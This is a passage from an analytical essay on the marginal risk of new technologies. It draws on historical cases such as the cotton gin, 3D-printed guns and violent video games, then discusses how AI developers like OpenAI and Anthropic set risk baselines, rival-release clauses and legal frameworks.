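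### The cotton gin

The cotton that grows across most of the American South has sticky seeds, and a worker needed about a day to remove them by hand from each pound of fibre. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, built in 1793, could clean about 50 pounds a day. American cotton production rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860.

In the traditional account, slavery was declining until the gin made it profitable again. The census figures don't fit this very well.

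| Census | Enslaved people | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1790 | 698,000 | – |
| 1800 | 894,000 | 28% |
| 1810 | 1,191,000 | 33% |
| 1820 | 1,538,000 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,000 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,000 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,000 | 29% |
| 1860 | 3,954,000 | 23% |

The number of enslaved people grew more than fivefold from 1790 to 1860, an average of about 28 per cent a decade. It had grown by roughly 23 per cent a decade in the twenty years before 1790, despite a war, so slavery was not declining before the cotton gin, though it grew faster afterwards. Most of the growth came from births, particularly after Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808.

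The cotton gin's effect is clearer from where people were enslaved than from the national total. The Mississippi Territory, which covered parts of what became Alabama and Mississippi, had about 3,500 enslaved people in 1800. By 1860, the two states had more than 870,000. Owners and traders forced about a million people to move to the cotton states and beyond, separating many of them from their families. This greatly increased suffering in a way the national total doesn't show.

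The gin saved labour in cleaning cotton, but it also increased the demand for labour to pick it. Once a machine could clean the cotton, output was limited by how much people could pick, and no machine picked cotton on a large scale until the middle of the twentieth century. Planters used enslaved people to meet the demand.

Historians disagree about how much Whitney's cotton gin contributed to the expansion of American slavery. Lakwete (2003), in *Inventing the Cotton Gin*, shows that planters already used roller gins and that other mechanics quickly improved on Whitney's design, and rejects the idea that his invention rescued slavery when it was dying out. The expansion also depended on growing demand from British mills and on land that the US government took from Native American nations. Olmstead and Rhode (2008) found that the amount of cotton a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled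 between 1801 and 1862. They attribute the increase mainly to better varieties of cotton, while Baptist (2014), in *The Half Has Never Been Told*, attributes it to systematic torture.

It is hardest to know what would have happened to slavery without cotton. Northern states were gradually abolishing it, and if southern states had eventually followed, the harm added by the gin would be enormous, even though the growth rate rose only moderately. If planters would have kept people enslaved to grow tobacco, rice and sugar, the added harm would be much smaller. The census can't settle this because it covers only what happened with the gin.

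### Printed guns where guns are plentiful and where they are scarce

Comparing the effects of one technology in different places is a fairer test than listing disasters. In 2013 an American activist group published plans for a 3D-printable pistol. If the saturation claim is right, printed guns should add little in the United States, where people own about 400 million guns, and more where guns are hard to get.

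The campaign group Everytown reported that 20 American police departments recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. But these are a small share of the guns that police recover from crimes, and even most homemade guns have come from kits of ready-made parts. Dasgupta cites an analysis in which the gun violence researcher Daniel Webster found that homicides were on track to fall by 46 per cent from their 2022 peak. Printed guns haven't caused a large national rise in killing, though they could have slowed that decline slightly, and they may matter for teenagers or people with convictions who can't buy a gun legally.

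In Europe, the main obstacle seems to be getting a gun at all. In 2020 a designer based in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no parts that European governments control. Police in several countries have since found extremists and criminals with printed guns or their parts. Yet such weapons have killed very few people there. In the best-known attack before the FGC-9's release, in Halle, Germany, in 2019, a man with homemade guns, some with printed parts, killed two people, and his weapons repeatedly jammed.

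This is less than we would expect from the scarcity of guns alone. One reason may be that ammunition is also hard to get in Europe, and a printer can't make it. Gangs can also buy smuggled or converted guns, which are more reliable. Or perhaps few Europeans who want to shoot somebody are willing to spend weeks building a weapon. Researchers haven't established which of these reasons matters most.

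Myanmar fits the prediction better. When the army seized power in February 2021, many people wanted to fight it, but few civilians had guns. Resistance groups made FGC-9s and used them in ambushes, partly to capture better weapons from soldiers. Printed guns became less important as the groups acquired military rifles. Many people would not call arming this resistance a harm, but the case shows that the technology can matter when highly motivated people are held back mainly by a lack of guns. There is no reliable estimate of how many FGC-9s the fighters made or how much the guns affected the war.

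The evidence partly supports the prediction. It also shows why counting how many times a new technology turns up is a poor test of whether it made a problem worse. American police have found hundreds of 3D-printed guns in a single year, but most Americans who use one could probably have used another gun.

### A feared worsening that did not come

Psychologist Amy Orben argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that people react to each new technology in much the same way. First, they worry about its effects on society, especially on children. Politicians then ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, without a theory that would let them learn from research on the previous technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, a new technology arrives and public attention moves to it. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study that concluded that more than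 half of the children it examined were severely addicted to radio crime dramas.

Orben argues that the cycle produces evidence too slowly to tell which worries are justified, not that every worry is mistaken. This argument also does little to support the saturation claim, because people in these panics usually thought they were seeing a new harm, not a small addition to an old one.

Violent video games are a better test, because youth violence in the United States was already near a record high when they became controversial. Senators first held a hearing about them in December 1993, and Doom, a first-person game about shooting monsters, came out the next day. Games became more realistic and far more popular over the next 25 years. But the number of young people arrested for violent crimes peaked in 1994 and was 78 per cent lower by 2020, according to the US Justice Department.

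Arrests in 2020 were unusually low because of the pandemic, and violence might have fallen even faster without violent video games. But studies of individuals also suggest that the games do little to increase violence. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) asked 1,004 British teenagers what they had been playing, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked carers to rate the teenagers' behaviour. They found no link between violent games and aggression. Some laboratory experiments have found small effects, usually on mild measures such as how loud a noise a player chooses for an opponent. Youth violence had plenty of room to rise, so these findings don't suggest it had reached a ceiling. Most teenagers were probably never kept from violence by a lack of violent entertainment.

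### Choosing cases by their outcome

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) warns in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that choosing cases by their outcome can mislead, and the same risk applies here. Some scholars had looked at a few fast-growing countries, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes included the other developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many countries with repressed unions had grown slowly.

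Fentanyl and ransomware are well known because they turned out badly. Historians rarely study technologies that left a severe problem unchanged, so we can't estimate from famous cases how often a new technology makes such a problem worse. It would be just as easy to add cases where technology made a problem worse, such as child abuse material online, as cases where it didn't, such as the 2024 elections. A fair estimate would require listing warnings made before the outcome was known and checking what happened after each one. The warnings about AI could eventually provide such a list if somebody records them now.

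The disasters refute one strong version of the saturation claim, that a problem can't get worse because it is already an epidemic. A single epidemic that got much worse is enough to disprove this. But to judge whether AI will make a particular harm much worse, it is more useful to compare what limits that harm with what limited the earlier ones.

| Case | What was limiting the harm | Did the technology remove the limit? | What happened |
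| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fentanyl | Few chemists could make it, and police could find them | Yes, along with online trade and weak regulation | US overdose deaths more than doubled from 2014 to 2022, then fell by about a third by 2025 |
| Ransomware | Collecting the ransom, and weak encryption | Bitcoin removed the first | Payments rose from millions of dollars a year to about $1 billion |
| Unwanted calls | The cost of calling and the risk of being traced | Largely | Calls rose steeply, then levelled off |
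| Radio in Germany | Probably fear of punishment or disapproval | Apparently, once the Nazis controlled it | More antisemitic acts, mostly where antisemitism was already strong |
| Radio in Rwanda | Recruiting people to kill | Disputed | One study attributes 10% of participation to radio |
| Cotton gin | Cleaning cotton by hand | Yes, and picking became the new limit | Slavery spread west, and the enslaved population grew moderately faster than before |
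| Printed guns in the United States | Not a shortage of guns | No | Police found more printed guns while homicides fell |
| Printed guns in Europe | Getting guns and ammunition | Only for guns | Arrests and seizures, but very few deaths |
| Printed guns in Myanmar | Getting guns | For a while | Resistance fighters used them until they had better weapons |
| Violent video games | Probably not a lack of violent entertainment | No | Youth violence fell |

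## What should the extra harm be measured against?

People who judge that printed guns add little harm in the United States are comparing them with the guns Americans already own. A new AI model could be compared with several baselines, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the model looks dangerous.

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a country expects 156 serious cyberattacks a year once it is out.

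| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI at all | 100 | 56 |
| Today's internet, without chatbots | 110 | 46 |
| The models already released | 150 | 6 |
| The models already released, plus an equally good one that a rival will release next month | 156 | 0 |

The first row counts the harm added by all AI, not just by the model in question, so it is more useful to a government judging the whole technology than to a company deciding on one release. The last row relies on a forecast of when the rival will release its model. If the rival is six months late, the company's release causes about three extra attacks in those six months.

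The second row is becoming hard to measure because search engines now put AI answers above their results. In a trial that compares AI users with people who have "only the internet", the internet-only group may also be using a weaker form of AI.

### A framework for marginal risk

The best-known attempt to organize such comparisons concerns open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw an open model or see how people use it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was how much more risk these models pose than closed models or older technology, and that evidence on this was limited.

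*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the question into six steps and works through two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures |
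| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had tools for this, some of them free | People used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Users can adapt open models to depict a particular person, and several real cases had caused harm |
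| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread isn't feasible, though platforms can act against specially adapted ones |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't tip the balance | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |
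| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Both harms were already common, so a count of existing cases wouldn't have separated them. The difference comes from the last three steps.

People who warn about a model often show that it can do something dangerous without checking whether a search engine can do the same. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls an MIT study that left out this comparison a cautionary tale. People who make the saturation claim often show only that the harm already exists. They also have to show that the model adds little to it and that existing defences can handle the addition. Those defences may not be enough in some cases, and Kapoor and colleagues suggested, for example, that AI-generated child abuse material might overwhelm the police.

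They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that these gaps don't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to demonstrate a marginal risk. The gaps don't show that the risk is small either. The framework doesn't cover what to do while the evidence is missing, which is often what the two sides disagree about most.

The software example also shows why the sixth step matters. By autumn 2026 British officials were linking a rise in attacks to AI tools that ran partly on cheap open models, so the answer to the fourth step had changed. Kapoor and colleagues wrote down the assumptions behind their "low", so a reader can see which ones to check again.

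Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, it misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and it can't make companies coordinate.

### Many small steps

Suppose each new model raises the expected harm by 5 per cent, and its developer compares it only with the previous model. After ten models, the expected harm is 63 per cent above the original baseline (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after twenty it is 165 per cent above (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). All twenty would pass a rule that lets each model add up to 10 per cent to the harm from the previous one, but a limit of 50 per cent above the original baseline would stop the ninth.

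The size of each step also depends on how often companies release models. If companies had reached the same 63 per cent in twenty releases instead of ten, each release would have added only 2.5 per cent. A developer can make each release look safer just by releasing more often.

Researchers also could not measure steps this small. Active Site's laboratory trial would probably not have detected even a doubling in the odds of success, so researchers could run a similar trial for each of the twenty models and find no significant difference in any.

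The steps may not compound in this way. If each model added 5 per cent of the original harm, twenty models would double it, and if the harm were near a ceiling, later models would add less. A company can also reasonably compare its new model with the last one, because it can't undo past releases, especially of models that people have downloaded. But it is a mistake to allow another 5 per cent each time without keeping track of the total.

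### Fixing the comparison at a date

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers and governments to define "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases, and to leave a margin of safety. The margin solves the problem only if the base case stays fixed, because otherwise the margin resets with each new model.

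OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Because the baseline doesn't move, twenty successive increases of 5 per cent would count as a single rise of 165 per cent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document for regulators, keeps the same comparison. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a different baseline for AI that speeds up AI research: OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

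Other parts of the 2026 document set no date for the comparison. A model belongs in the lowest tier for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines. As search engines improve, a model could be barely better than a search engine but far better than the tools of 2021, and so fit two tiers at once. Presumably the higher tier would apply. The lowest tier for cyberattacks likewise includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve every year.

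OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which dangers its main framework covers. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework applies only to specific threats that pass every test. A strict reading of "net new" would assume the saturation claim, because it would exclude any harm that already exists, even if AI doubles it. But OpenAI evidently doesn't read the phrase that strictly, since its "High" level covers capabilities that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm".

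Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, also uses a fixed comparison. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic uses two baselines in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for progress to become twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools kept it steady. AI has then doubled the rate progress would otherwise have had, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July that such a case would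 not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue.

Measuring against a fixed date has drawbacks. Researchers who want to compare a model with the tools of 2021 must recreate those tools. The comparison also includes the effects of other improvements since then, such as better instructional videos or cheaper equipment, unless researchers separate them. And once one model has crossed the threshold, every better model will too, so the test no longer shows what the latest release adds. Developers could avoid most of these problems by reporting comparisons with both a fixed date and the previous model.

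### When a rival has released something similar

Even if a company sets its baseline at a fixed date, it may let a competitor's release change that baseline. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

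The check on overall risk is a marginal risk test whose baseline includes the rival's model. If the rival's model has already raised the expected number of attacks from 100 to 150, a second model that raises the number to 152 may not seem to increase the risk meaningfully. Yet the second model might have added 50 attacks if it had come first.

OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. That month, the newsletter The Rundown AI noted that the framework still allowed adjustments after a rival's release. That allowance may not last, because OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework's section on assessing and mitigating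 risk makes no exception for rivals. OpenAI says there that it won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level.

Anthropic once committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, but it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons are in the first group, so a rival's carelessness would not justify weakening them.

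For the most capable models, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if its competitors all have strong safeguards, it will match them. Neither promise covers the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the case Anthropic's argument for the change is about. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

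But Anthropic has made it harder to use the marginal argument without disclosing it. The company must say when its models pose a high risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other companies' models already do. If it relies on that small addition to go ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how it compares with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

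### What the law adds

Company frameworks now have some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A law like California's holds a company only to what its framework says, so if the company has reserved the right to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, doing so may not be a violation. OpenAI's framework for California is the 2026 document, however, so an adjustment that its older framework permits could still violate the newer one.

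The EU code could set a limit that doesn't depend on rivals. Its second draft, from December 2024, would have had developers state when they would stop because they couldn't keep risk "below an unacceptable level", as Raman and colleagues quote it. That wording refers to the risk itself, but if each developer decides what is acceptable, competitors can still influence the decision. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve company frameworks and scored all of them below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They recommend that companies state this explicitly, partly because outsiders could then see if a company weakened its standards.

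### Does one company's restraint change anything?

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. This resembles the excuse of Glover's chemist, except that Anthropic also argues that refusing might make things worse.

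How much a company's safeguards achieve depends on what people do after its model refuses them. Suppose 100 people ask the model for dangerous help and it refuses 95 of them. If 60 of those 95 get the same help from a rival's model, 65 people get help. Without safeguards, all 100 would, so the safeguards still stop 35 people from getting help, even though the rival released its model first. The safeguards achieve nothing only if all 95 switch and the rival's model is just as good. Among the biologists Anthropic banned, those behind the virology platform switched to a rival's model, while the bird flu researcher seems to have made do with weaker models.

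The main argument against rival-release clauses is that each company can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. Suppose three developers block 95, 90 and 60 per cent of dangerous requests. Unless the check on overall risk stopped them, the first two could drop to 61 per cent under a clause like OpenAI's and still be more protective than the third. Most of their extra protection would be gone, and a newcomer that blocked only 30 per cent could start the process again.

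A leading AI company can pause work for a while without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to carry on. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold on 26 August. But a pause of weeks is weak evidence about whether a company could hold out for a year.

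Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. In such a game, a promise that depends on what the others do can be better than no promise, because the others then know that their restraint will be returned. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safeguards works this way, but a clause that only allows a company to relax its safeguards gives rivals no such reason to be careful.

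Some of the companies now want limits that bind everyone. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders proposed in November that developers agree on how far AI may surpass people and require safeguards before each step up. A shared limit would change the baseline from "what my rivals will release anyway" to "what happens if none of us releases it". Measured that way, every company's release adds to the harm. Someone would also have to check that companies were complying, since a company that suspected a rival of cheating could again argue that the rival would release the same thing anyway.
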